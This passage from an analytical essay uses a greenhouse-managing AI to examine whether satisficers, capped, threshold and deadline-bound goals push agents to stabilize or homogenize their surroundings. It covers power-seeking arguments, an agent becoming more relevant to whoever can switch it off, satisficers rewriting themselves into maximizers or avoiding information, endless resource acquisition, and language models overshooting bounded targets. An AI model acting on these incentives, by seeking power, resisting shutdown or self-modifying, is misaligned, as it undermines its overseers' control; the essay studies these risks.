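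The system would not convert things that are more useful as they are. It would keep a hedge of wild flowers if bees from the hedge added more to the tomato harvest than tomatoes planted in its place. The forum essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* proposes that a superintelligence would likewise preserve human civilization as a source of patterns to learn from. Such protection lasts only until the system has a better substitute. For example, it would dig up the hedge if it acquired machines that pollinated the tomatoes using fewer resources than the bees.

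Conversion may also make the harvest less steady. In the earlier example of a hundred beds, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, planting a single crop made the number of failures far more variable without changing its average. A linear maximizer ignores variability, so it would plant a single strain of tomato everywhere if that strain yielded even 1 per cent more per bed. An agent that valued the logarithm of its harvest would refuse, since a one-in-ten chance of losing everything has an infinitely negative value on that scale. A linear maximizer would have a reason to keep other strains only if a total failure also reduced its future harvests, for example by leaving it with no seed.

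Whether conversion produces uniformity also depends on what the agent maximizes. Suppose a system has 100 beds, and its utility is the square root of the number of tomato beds plus the square root of the number of bean beds. Planting only tomatoes gives it a utility of 10, and planting 50 beds of each gives it about 14.1, so it plants both. A system built to maximize the number of distinct tomato strains would fill the valley with as many as it could breed, clearing away everything else to make room.

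## Satisficing

Unlike an open-ended maximizer, a satisficer can have enough. Whether it leaves the rest of the world alone depends on what counts as enough and on how it chooses among the plans that provide it.

The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who wanted a theory of choice for people and organizations that lack the information or computing power to find the best option. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. This is the seller's aspiration level. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller takes the first that reaches it, without calculating whether a better one might follow. Simon named this behaviour satisficing in a 1956 paper.

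Under Simon's rule for uncertain outcomes, an agent looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which is also what Ashby required of a regulator. An agent that follows this rule must reject a plan that would fail in a rare frost, however good the plan's average result, so it can have a strong reason to remove disturbances.

A satisficer has other ways to cope when it finds no satisfactory option. Simon expects a persistent agent to search for more options and a less persistent one to lower its aspiration level. When he gave students and friends a problem whose payoff depended heavily on one uncertain event, they tried to reduce their exposure to the event, rather than control it, by inventing options that were less sensitive to it. But Simon expects aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, so an agent that has made its surroundings easier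 to manage may start to demand more.

### Averages and guarantees

Discussions of AI often use the looser definition given earlier, which requires only that a plan's expected result reach the level. Suppose the greenhouse yields one crate of tomatoes per hour of sunlight. As before, it gets 8 or 12 hours of sunlight a day unless the mirrors and shades fix the amount at 10. The table shows which requirements each plan meets.

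| Daily requirement | Sunlight varies | Sunlight fixed at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yield of at least 9 crates | Met (10) | Met (10) |
| At least 9 crates with 40% probability | Met (50%) | Met (100%) |
| At least 9 crates with 95% probability | Not met (50%) | Met (100%) |
| At least 11 crates with 40% probability | Met (50%) | Not met (0%) |

If the system requires an expected yield of 9 crates, it has no reason to steady the sunlight, because the varying weather already gives an expected yield of 10. The same is true if it needs 9 crates with a probability of only 40 per cent. If it needs them with a probability of 95 per cent, it has to act, and it must stabilize the sunlight if the mirrors and shades are its only tool. In the last row, stabilizing would guarantee failure, as it did for the greenhouse that needed 11 hours of sunlight to survive.

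Even under the 95 per cent requirement, the system has alternatives to changing the weather if it has other tools. A lamp that added one crate's worth of light on dull days would bring the daily yield to 9 or 12 crates. The period over which the system measures its yield matters too. If it needs an average of 9 crates a day over a 30-day month, and the days are independent, it has a 99.7 per cent chance of meeting the requirement while the weather still varies.

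A satisficer that does stabilize its environment gains nothing by going further than its goal requires. In this example, narrowing the sunlight to 9 or 11 hours would be enough. If the required probability of success is higher, the system has to deal with rarer events. An agent that must succeed on 95 per cent of days can ignore a frost that comes once in a thousand days, but one that must succeed on 99.99 per cent of days has to deal with it.

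### Whether satisficers become maximizers

A satisficer may become a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent whose goal is an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets that goal once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten, and has no need to make more or keep counting them.

A commenter on the essay writes this agent's goal as min(E[paperclips], 9), where E is the expected value, and contrasts it with E[min(paperclips, 9)]. Armstrong's agent would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. An agent with the second goal maximizes a capped utility, so it would refuse the gamble and make nine paperclips.

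Armstrong argues that a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer should therefore expect any plan it has to turn out at least as well if it first turns itself into a maximizer and lets that maximizer carry out the plan. An agent that can rewrite its own code may find this easier than working out a complicated plan itself. Armstrong allows an exception if others would penalize the agent for being a maximizer.

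This shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer has to do it. An example from the discussion supplies a case where it does. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she can refuse them and get ten instead. Sally knows that after winning she would take the nine, because nine is enough. Her expected total is therefore

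½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which falls short of her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Sally can reach her target only if she ensures in advance that she will refuse an offer that would satisfy her at the time. She can do this by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

The conclusion depends on how Sally makes decisions. If she chose a complete strategy before the toss and kept to it, she could commit to refusing the nine without rewriting herself. When several strategies reach the target, such an agent can still choose among them in ways a maximizer would not. Another commenter objects that the example switches between two definitions of a satisficer. If Sally's utility stops rising at nine paperclips, she does not care whether she gets nine or ten, so she gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximizer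 with a bounded utility function, and the participants agree that the remaining dispute is about words.

The change matters less for the variety of the world than it sounds. If the greenhouse system became an open-ended maximizer of tomatoes, it would still gain nothing from steadier sunlight, but it would now have a reason to replace the valley's other crops. A satisficer could have the same effect by building a maximizing machine to do its work and leaving it running after the target was met, which another commenter considers the more serious danger.

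### Having too much

In 2017 Armstrong considered "doubly bounded" agents, whose goals set both a lower and an upper limit on an expected amount. Such an agent has no general reason to become a maximizer, since a maximizer would exceed the upper limit. But an upper limit on an expected value can make information harmful to the agent.

Suppose the greenhouse system wants its expected yield to be between 9 and 11 crates. Before it knows the day's weather, it expects 10 and is satisfied. A perfect forecast would change that expectation to 8 or 12, both outside the range. On a bright day the system could throw a crate away, but on a dull day it couldn't raise the yield. If it judges how well it is doing by its current expectation, it would rather not see the forecast. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts doesn't apply to this system, because the theorem is about agents that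 maximize expected utility.

A lower limit alone can cause the same problem, since a forecast of a dull day lowers the expected yield from 10 to 8. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, someone suggests requiring an agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold once it has reached it. Someone replies that the agent would then blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no later information could lower its expected utility.

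The system can therefore ignore the forecast instead of using mirrors to fix the sunlight at 10 hours. Both have the same effect on its expectations. With fixed sunlight, the forecast would contain no bad news, so the system could safely read it. The problem disappears if the system judges its whole plan in advance. Half of all days bring 8 crates and half bring 12, so the plan has an expected yield of 10 whether or not the system reads the forecast each morning.

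### Which acceptable plan

Armstrong later came to see the undefined behaviour of satisficers as a more basic problem. Suppose an agent can make a paperclip by pressing a button, and one paperclip is enough. It would meet this requirement by simply pressing the button, but also by first rewriting itself as a maximizer of almost anything, or turning the universe into cream cheese, and then pressing it.

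In the greenhouse, if an expected yield of 9 crates is enough, a satisficer can leave the weather alone, fix the sunlight, or put a glass roof over the valley and plant tomatoes in every bed. Its goal neither rewards nor discourages drastic simplification. A maximizer that would lose by stabilizing the weather has a reason to leave it alone, but a satisficer above its threshold doesn't.

The outcome then depends on a tie-breaking rule that the goal doesn't contain. An agent that picks the acceptable plan requiring the least effort leaves the weather alone when it is good enough. Otherwise, it compares the effort that mirrors and lamps require, as a maximizer would. If an agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, the outcome depends on its search order, which Simon concedes no theory predicts. If an agent picks at random, the outcome depends on which plans are most numerous, and satisficing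 may then become dangerous.

### Power without uniformity

Turner has extended results about randomly chosen goals to satisficers, modeled as agents that pick at random among the outcomes whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose a robot can go to a place with only cherries or to a place with apples and bananas. Averaged over every way of assigning three utilities to the three fruits, it ends up with the cherries one time in three. It goes to the other place more often because more outcomes are available there.

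Power has the same advantage, since an agent that stays switched on and controls more resources can reach more outcomes. In Turner's account, the tendency to seek power requires that changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes, which is as true of a satisficer as of a maximizer. The agent must also choose among outcomes, not merely among actions. A Pac-Man player pressing random buttons soon dies, but one that picks a random final state and works towards it usually has to survive the first level. A satisficer that takes the first adequate plan it finds may therefore avoid the tendency if its search favours modest plans.

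The argument does not apply straightforwardly to reducing variety. Suppose the greenhouse system can acquire adjustable mirrors that set each day's sunlight at 8, 10 or 12 hours. Over ten days they allow 59,049 sequences, only three of which have the same sunlight every day. A system choosing among these at random would almost certainly produce a varied sequence. Mirrors welded in place at 10 hours would allow only one sequence, so counting outcomes favours the adjustable mirrors.

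The argument also doesn't show that a satisficer would replace chance with certainty. Turner's proof works by swapping the labels on outcomes, which can turn a certainty of apples into a certainty of cherries, or one even gamble into another, but can't turn a gamble into a certainty. The proof therefore doesn't compare a future in which the weather determines the sunlight with one in which the system does. If the system did take control, its neighbours would still see varied days, but the system would choose how they varied.

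### Aspiration-based designs

One response is to specify how an agent should choose among acceptable plans. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals are ranges, which it calls aspirations. For example, an AI managing the climate might be asked to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. An ordinary satisficer can still maximize, but for an agent with an upper limit, maximizing may count as failure.

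In the simplest version, the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. This is possible whenever the number lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can achieve, since it can randomize between the plans that produce them. SatisfIA points out that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average temperature. The project's algorithm looks for more moderate actions and passes a suitable aspiration on to each later step, adjusted to what has happened. In the greenhouse example, an aspiration of 10 crates would become 12 on a bright day and 8 on a dull one, so the agent would have no reason to avoid forecasts.

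*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once and proves that it meets any achievable aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct. The quantities can include probabilities of events, so an agent could aim for an expected yield of 9 to 11 crates and at most a 5 per cent chance of crop failure.

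The guarantee still leaves many acceptable plans. Turner's result also covers agents that accept only plans with a particular expected utility, so an upper limit alone does not avoid it. Dima and colleagues propose choosing among the acceptable plans using criteria that make the agent safer, and two of their suggested criteria directly concern variety.

One is low variance of the total. In the greenhouse, this rewards holding the sunlight constant, which cuts the variance of the daily yield from 4 to zero, even though the aspiration alone gave the system no reason to do so.

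The other is a low "disordering potential", which is meant to keep an agent out of positions from which it could throw its environment into disorder, whether deliberately or through a fault. It is the highest entropy of future events that the agent could cause if it tried. Measured in bits, the potential H of a state s is

H(s) = log₂ Σ 2^H(s,a),

where the sum runs over the available actions a, and H(s,a) is the highest entropy that can follow action a. Over a single day in the greenhouse, mirrors that can set the sunlight at 8, 10 or 12 hours have a potential of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With no mirrors, the weather supplies 1 bit. With mirrors welded at 10 hours, the potential is zero. The criterion counts nature's randomness along with the agent's, so it discourages the power to create disorder but also favours removing the natural variation for good.

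Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any such criterion. They suggest combining several criteria, including similarity to a default such as human behaviour, and letting the agent choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely. Similarity to what growers normally do would count against the welded mirrors. Dima and colleagues argue that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, but SatisfIA elsewhere warns that unsafe ways of meeting a goal may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid them.

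Simple criteria can also fail to prevent extreme actions. SatisfIA describes an agent that needs 14 apples within a week and can harvest at most six a day. One rule meant to discourage such actions made it harvest six on each of the first two days. A similar rule made it wait for four days and then harvest six on each of the last two.

These designs are still at an early stage. *Aspiration based Q learning*, a 2023 report on a version that learned by trial and error, found promising results in problems with a single repeated choice, but not in more complex environments. The project then turned to planning with a known model of the world, where its guarantees apply.

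Heitzig's more recent work returns to a form of maximizing. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) introduced the approach, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop it further. Their agent favours actions that score highly on a measure of human power, without always taking the highest-scoring one. With their suggested settings, a person's power in bits is

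log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum runs over the goals the person might have, and C is the probability of attaining each one, reduced for delay. A person who could attain any of eight goals with certainty would have 3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham argue from theory and stylized cases that such an agent would avoid irreversible changes to the environment, and leave experiments to a companion paper. In the valley, the agent would have a reason to keep the sky open if a roof would rule out things the neighbours might want to do. But squaring the probabilities also favours reliable results. If we ignore delay, four goals, each of which a person can attain with probability one half, amount to 0 bits, while two that the person can attain with certainty amount to 1 bit. The agent could therefore prefer a more predictable valley where the neighbours could attempt fewer things.

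## Goals bounded by a cap, a threshold or a deadline

An order for ten tonnes of tomatoes by October limits what a greenhouse system needs to achieve. A satisficer would stop once its chance of filling the order was good enough, but a system that maximizes expected utility may keep trying to raise that chance, even from 98 to 99 per cent. Steadier weather might raise it, depending mostly on how the order compares with what the valley normally provides.

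### Caps

Suppose the system gets one unit of utility for each hour of sunlight, up to a cap of 9 units a day, so V(d) = min(d, 9). The weather again brings 8 or 12 hours with equal probability. The system gets 8 units on a dull day and 9 on a bright one, an average of 8.5. If mirrors and shades fixed the sunlight at 10 hours, it would get 9 every day, a gain of 0.5. Stabilizing helps because the cap prevents the extra sunlight on bright days from making up for the dull days, as it would without the cap.

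| Daily cap | Average when sunlight varies | Value at a steady 10 hours | Gain from stabilizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The system reaches a cap of 8 every day and never reaches a cap of 15, so it has no incentive to reduce variation in sunlight in either case. It has that incentive only when the cap falls within the range that the weather produces.

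A cap can also make an agent that benefits from variation do worse under it. The system that adjusted its plant feed to the weather scored 32 on a dull day, 72 on a bright one and 50 at a steady 10 hours. If its utility stops growing at 60, its average in varying weather falls from 52 to 46, so it gains 4 from stabilizing the weather instead of losing 2. Capping an open-ended goal can therefore strengthen the incentive to control the weather, even though it weakens the incentive to turn ever more of the valley into tomatoes.

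### Thresholds

Some goals are all or nothing. For example, a system's utility might be 1 if it gets enough sunlight and 0 otherwise. As in the satisficing examples, fixing the sunlight at 10 hours changes the chance of success from 50% to 100% if the system needs 9 hours, or to 0% if it needs 11.

The pattern also holds for disturbances that can take many values. Suppose the hours of sunlight follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the system needs at least R hours. Its chance of success is

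Φ((μ − R)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. When μ is greater than R, a smaller σ makes the fraction larger and success more likely. When μ is less than R, the fraction is negative, and a smaller σ makes success less likely. The table uses a mean of 10 hours.

| Hours needed | Success when σ = 2 | Success when σ = 1 |
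|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 9 | 69% | 84% |
| 11 | 31% | 16% |
| 14 | 2% | almost 0% |

Halving the standard deviation changes the chance of success by 15 percentage points when the threshold is one hour from the mean, but by only about 2 points when it is four hours away. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, prove more generally that, for a given σ, the difference between a variable option and a constant one with the same mean shrinks towards zero as the mean moves away from the threshold on either side.

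The agent can also raise the mean. With a threshold of 9, an extra hour of sunlight a day would raise the chance of success from 69 to 84 per cent, as much as halving σ would. An agent whose average is below the threshold has a reason to raise that average but no reason to reduce variation. Once the average passes the threshold, reducing variation starts to help, but it soon matters very little if the average keeps rising. A very capable agent with a modest threshold might therefore have less reason to reduce variation in its surroundings than an agent that can only just meet its threshold.

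With two thresholds, an agent may prefer an intermediate amount of variation. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) describes an animal that needs some food to survive the night and more to reproduce as well. Suppose the greenhouse has the same kind of payoffs, so that less than 9 hours of sunlight is worth nothing, at least 9 hours is worth 5 units, and at least 11 hours is worth 7. A steady 10 hours yields 5. Alternating between 9 and 11 hours yields 6 on average, while alternating between 8 and 12 yields only 3.5. This system would therefore narrow the natural range by half, to between 9 and 11 hours, but no further.

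### Birds in winter

The animal example comes from the study of risk-sensitive foraging, which asks how animals choose between food sources that differ in variability. In the best-known model, which Stephens published in 1981, a small bird must store enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night. It can use either of two food sources that provide the same amount on average, one more variable than the other. The bird should choose the steadier source if it can expect to exceed its requirement, and the more variable one if it can expect to fall short, because it then needs more than the average amount of food to survive.

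Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested this prediction on four small songbirds in aviaries kept at 10 °C. One dish always held the same number of millet seeds. The other was equally likely to hold fewer or more, but held the same number on average. In each experiment, a bird first visited each dish 12 times to learn what it offered, then chose freely between them 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more of these 25 visits to one dish as a preference.

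A junco needed about 602 more seeds between 9 a.m. and dusk to balance a full day's energy use. Caraco controlled each bird's chances of meeting its energy needs by withholding food for one to four hours and then setting how fast seeds arrived.

| Expected energy | Preferred constant dish | No preference | Preferred variable dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than needed | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| About as much as needed | 11 | 16 | 3 |
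| Less than needed | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The threshold model may not explain this switch. The birds with too little food were on course to receive about 270 of the 602 seeds they needed by dusk. The most variable dish in those tests held either no seeds or eight. If a bird had used it for the rest of the day, its total would have had a standard deviation of only about 33 seeds, so the gamble offered practically no chance of reaching 602. To defend the model against experiments in which animals showed no preference, Lim and colleagues argue that the choice hardly matters far from the threshold. By the same reasoning, strong preferences so far from the threshold are poor evidence for the model. The juncos may have been following a habit that helps them in the wild, where a lucky find can be larger.

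Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the switch. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. Negative results have come more often from larger species, for which one hungry day is less dangerous. Houston and Rosenström also point out that monkeys and people often abandon a variable option after a bad result, which the model never predicts. They conclude that the field has no simple general account that fits the data. The arithmetic of thresholds is still valid, but these experiments are weak evidence that real agents act on it. The animals also had no way to make their food supply steadier. A hungry animal in nature has other options, and Caraco reports a reviewer's suggestion that it might do better to reduce its energy needs.

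### The pursuit of ever greater certainty

An agent with a threshold can nearly always become slightly more certain of having met it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Bostrom argues that if this had no relevant downside for the agent, it might go on acquiring resources without limit. *Superintelligence 12*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, summarizes the same argument for an AI that wants ten paperclips.

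Suppose that filling the tomato order has a utility of 1, that failing has a utility of 0, and that the system is 99.9 per cent sure it has packed ten tonnes. Further action can then add at most 0.001 to its expected utility. If each recount would find and correct nine-tenths of the remaining errors, the first adds 0.0009, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. But if recounting has no downside and the system's utility depends only on filling the order, another recount always has a higher expected utility than stopping, and a maximizer will choose it however small the gain.

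Even a small penalty for recounting changes this. If each recount lowers the system's utility by 0.0001, the system does the first and skips the second. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) applies this rule to its agents by subtracting a penalty for computation from their utility, so they stop planning once further planning would gain them no more than the penalty it adds. A second goal can have the same effect. If the packing machines could produce beans worth more than 0.00009 in the time a second recount takes, the system will produce beans instead.

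Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to fall steeply as technology matures, so an AI might keep adding safeguards despite steeply declining returns. In this example, a tenfold fall in cost makes one more recount worthwhile, and a millionfold fall makes six more worthwhile. This is far from unlimited expansion, but if the cost kept falling, the recounts would never stop for good, and a single very thorough recount could itself require a great deal of equipment.

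Recounting reduces only the system's own uncertainty, though the counting equipment may displace whatever was there before. A system seeking certainty has a reason to stabilize its surroundings only while something can still undo its success. If the tomatoes have to stay in the store until October, fire, mould, thieves and anyone who might cancel the order are all threats. Removing all these threats is still worth no more than the remaining chance of failure.

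The effect of a penalty also depends on what it covers. A system penalized only for its own electricity use could still use its neighbours' land without penalty. A penalty on effort can even favour stabilizing, as it did for the system with a fixed target.

Developers often limit the effort of current AI agents from outside. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual bounds in software for running language-model agents: limits on turns, time, retries and how many times a process can call itself, as well as budgets. Without an effective bound, an agent can repeat the same cycle of model and tool calls indefinitely. Such a limit stops the agent but, unlike a penalty in its utility function, gives it no reason to prefer stopping.

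*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examined agents searching for information with a failing tool. The agents generally recognized that the results were useless, but they rarely stopped searching and answered, even after five such judgments. Telling them their budget generally moved their stopping point to the deadline. Forcing them to stop based on their own judgments raised their success in most tests, although the result for Claude Sonnet 5 narrowly missed statistical significance. Bostrom's agent also fails to stop, but it continues because each test has some value to it, whereas these agents continued after judging that the results had none.

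### Deadlines

Making the surroundings more predictable is an investment. If the system pays once and then saves the same amount in every later period, stabilizing is worthwhile only when

saving per period × periods left > cost of stabilizing.

The earlier system with a cap of 9 units a day gains 0.5 units a day from steady sunlight. Suppose the mirrors and shades take 30 units to build and none to run, so the system recovers those units after 60 days. It could instead install a lamp that adds an hour of light on dull days, which would also bring it to its cap every day. The lamp takes 5 units to install and uses 0.2 units on each dull day, or 0.1 a day on average. The table shows the system's expected net gain compared with doing nothing.

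| Days left | Lamp | Mirrors and shades |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −25 |
| 100 | 35 | 20 |
| 400 | 155 | 170 |

With 10 days left, the system does nothing about the weather. With 100 days, it buys the lamp and responds to each dull day. It uses mirrors to steady the sunlight only if it has more than 250 days, because they then save enough on running the lamp to justify their higher initial cost. A short deadline can therefore remove the incentive to change the environment, even when the system would benefit from steadier conditions every day.

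A goal with no deadline has the opposite effect, since a lasting saving of any fixed size will eventually outweigh any one-off loss. An agent that discounts the future is an exception. If each day counts for 1 per cent less than the day before, an endless series of equal daily savings is worth only as much as 100 days of undiscounted savings, and the system again chooses the lamp.

Many orders specify a total rather than a daily amount, so the incentive to steady the sunlight changes with the system's progress. Suppose each hour of sunlight yields one crate, and the system is on the last day before its deadline. If it needs 8 crates or fewer, it will succeed whatever the weather, and if it needs more than 12, it will fail. It should steady the sunlight if it needs 9 or 10 crates and let it vary if it needs 11 or 12. Houston and Rosenström report that the foraging rule also holds for repeated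 choices, and that the variable option is better whenever the bird currently expects to fall short at dusk. The system may want steady sunlight one week and variable sunlight the next, so it has a reason to prefer folding mirrors to mirrors welded in place.

A deadline also ends recounting. Once October has passed, nothing can change whether the order was ready on time, so checking again has no value unless the system doubts the date. An instruction to fill the order as soon as possible doesn't have this effect, because fixing a mistake late would still be better than never fixing it. But a deadline doesn't limit what the agent does beforehand. A system that cares only about October might drain the valley's lake in September, since the dry months that follow don't affect its goal.

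### Narrow scope

The scope of a goal is the part of the world that counts towards it. A system whose goal covers only one bed can ignore disturbances that never reach the bed and counter most others on the spot, as with a fixed target. A deadline lets it ignore even more, because a distant disturbance matters only if it can reach the bed in time. A storm 2,000 kilometres away that travels 500 kilometres a day would take four days to arrive, so the system has no reason to act if its order is due in three. If the order were due in a month, the system might have to prepare, but closing the shutters would probably be much easier than stopping the storm.

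Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about what happened within a small volume of space, such as the space its home planet occupied, could use resources from the rest of the universe. It could build computers to work out better uses for the region, and ever stronger defences to protect it. This argument assumes that the agent has an unlimited future and can expand using very few resources. Bostrom allows that an agent without the technology to expand so easily may not find expansion worthwhile. A system with a month to fill an order could not recover the resources it used to colonize space, and nothing it sent to another star would return in time to help.

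Physical distance is also only a partial guide to what counts as nearby. A person on another continent who can switch the greenhouse off with a message is more relevant to the system's goal than a farmer in the next field who can't affect the greenhouse. Narrow scope gives the system no reason to interfere with the farmer, but it doesn't remove any reason the system had to influence the person who can switch the greenhouse off.

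### Whether language models treat bounded targets as bounded

A limit helps only if the agent stays within it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple text-based simulations. Each test had ten runs of 100 steps, and the model received its reward after every step.

In one task, each model had to keep a quantity at a target while random changes pushed it up or down. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, which raised the quantity. If the quantity was too high, the model could only wait for it to fall. The reward was highest at the target and decreased as the quantity moved away from it in either direction. Both models largely succeeded.

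A second task had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, and both models often failed after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began raising one of them and finished 227 above the target. In another, it increased its consumption by 5 units at almost every step from step 31 onwards. By the end it was consuming more than 300 units per step, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. The random changes in the published extracts never exceed 7 units, so they cannot explain this.

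In a third task, which had no targets, the model divided limited effort between two quantities with diminishing returns, so a balanced division earned the most. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort fairly evenly at first but put all of it into one quantity from the eleventh step, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that an explicit hint about balancing improved performance considerably but did not prevent every failure. Some runs succeeded to the end, but models that began to fail usually did not recover.

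Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to runaway optimization, although the models were not maximizing their reward, since every unit above the target reduced it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions, fallen back on an assumption from training that more is better, or learned to favour one objective over a balance because their training simply added up different rewards. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

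Pihlakas and Kuriakose aimed to illustrate kinds of failure and did not report overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024, and more capable ones may do better. The simulations also gave the models no way to reduce the random changes, so we cannot tell from the results whether a model with a bounded target would try to steady its environment. The results do show that a clearly stated target, with a reward to match, did not reliably keep these models within bounds. If a greenhouse system drifted in this way, we could no longer use its cap to predict what it would do to the valley. It might stop trying to keep the sunlight steady and start replacing the neighbours' crops with tomatoes, even though it had filled its order weeks earlier.

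## What formal results say about goals in general

We needed to know the greenhouse system's goal to work out what it would do to the weather. We may not know a future AI system's goals that exactly, and some researchers have asked what they could predict without that knowledge. Two of their results seem to show that merely having a goal inclines an agent towards a more predictable world. One concerns goals drawn at random, and the other shows that maximizing any utility function amounts to making the world easier to describe.

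### Goals drawn at random

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) tests Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. If intelligence is compatible with any goal, as Bostrom holds, we can treat the goal of a carelessly designed superintelligence as a random draw from all possible goals. A goal assigns a number to each "world", which is a complete way that events could turn out.

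Gallow assumes that the agent's values for different worlds are drawn independently, with the same expected value for every world. Each value is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected value as below it. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

With only two acts, these assumptions produce no bias, because the difference between the two expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the acts are. If the greenhouse system can either hold the sunlight at 10 hours or leave it to the usual weather of 8 or 12 hours, exactly half of all random goals favour each option.

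A bias can appear when there are three or more acts. It depends on the magnitude of each act's probability distribution, which is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities:

magnitude = √(Σ p²).

An act with a smaller magnitude leaves more to chance. A certain outcome has a magnitude of 1, a fair coin toss about 0.71, and four equally likely outcomes 0.5. If the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an act's expected utility has a standard deviation of σ times its magnitude. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two random values, which often partly cancel, so it is less likely to be extreme than the value of a single world.

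An act usually has to be well above average to be the best of several, so a wide spread of possible values helps. In Gallow's illustration, an agent has a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of choosing each of three acts. The same figures result if the acts lead to one certain outcome, two equally likely outcomes and four equally likely outcomes, respectively.

| Act | Best of the three | In the middle | Worst of the three |
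|---|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Fair coin | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Four equal chances | 29% | 42% | 29% |

The certain outcome is also the most likely to be the worst. Reversing a goal, so that the agent wants whatever it would have avoided, gives another goal that is just as likely, and turns every best act into a worst one. Averaged over random goals, certainty is therefore worth no more than uncertainty. The certain outcome ranks first more often when there are several options because its value tends to be more extreme, whether high or low.

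The bias depends on the ratio between magnitudes, so it can be larger than in this illustration. Ten days of weather can unfold in 1,024 equally likely ways, so leaving the sunlight alone for ten days has a magnitude of 1/32. Suppose the system can hold the sunlight at 10 hours a day, or leave it alone and water the plants in the morning or the evening. Holding it steady is then best for 49 per cent of random goals and worst for another 49 per cent. Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes no difference if it is unrelated to the sunlight and the same for every act, because it shrinks all three magnitudes by the same factor.

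Even so, no act can be best for more than half of all random goals, because the best act must beat every rival, and an act beats any given rival only half the time. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is a minimum of 25 per cent with three acts.

### Whether the goal covers how things come about

These figures apply to what Gallow calls grand-world decisions, in which the description of a world includes the agent's own choice. In a small-world decision, the description omits that choice, so different acts can lead to the same world.

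Suppose the greenhouse system can hold the sunlight at 8 hours, hold it at 12, or leave it to the weather. If its goal covers only the hours of sunlight, this is a small-world decision. The value of leaving the sunlight to the weather is the average of the values of an 8-hour and a 12-hour day. An average can't exceed the larger of the two, so no goal of this kind makes the weather better than both mirror settings.

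In a grand-world decision, 12 hours under an open sky and 12 hours produced by mirrors are different worlds, and the system may value them differently. It might also prefer not to know what tomorrow will be like. Leaving the weather alone is then the best act for 30 per cent of random goals, and each setting of the mirrors is best for 35 per cent.

Gallow argues that grand-world decisions are the right model for predicting what a real agent will do. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π may not want to interrupt its work to seize more resources, and a description that omits the agent's choices would leave out this reluctance. But the greenhouse systems in the earlier examples care about sunlight and tomatoes, not about where the sunlight and tomatoes come from. The small-world model fits such agents better, and the bias against chance is much stronger for them.

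That stronger bias depends on what the agent can do. In the example, the system chooses certainty because the mirrors can produce whichever kind of day it prefers. If they could only hold the sunlight at 10 hours, the system would again have just two acts to choose between, and half of all random goals would favour leaving the sunlight to the weather. A small-world agent with full control removes variation to get its favourite outcome, just as the system with the plant feed would have chosen 12 hours every day.

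### Eliminating other agents

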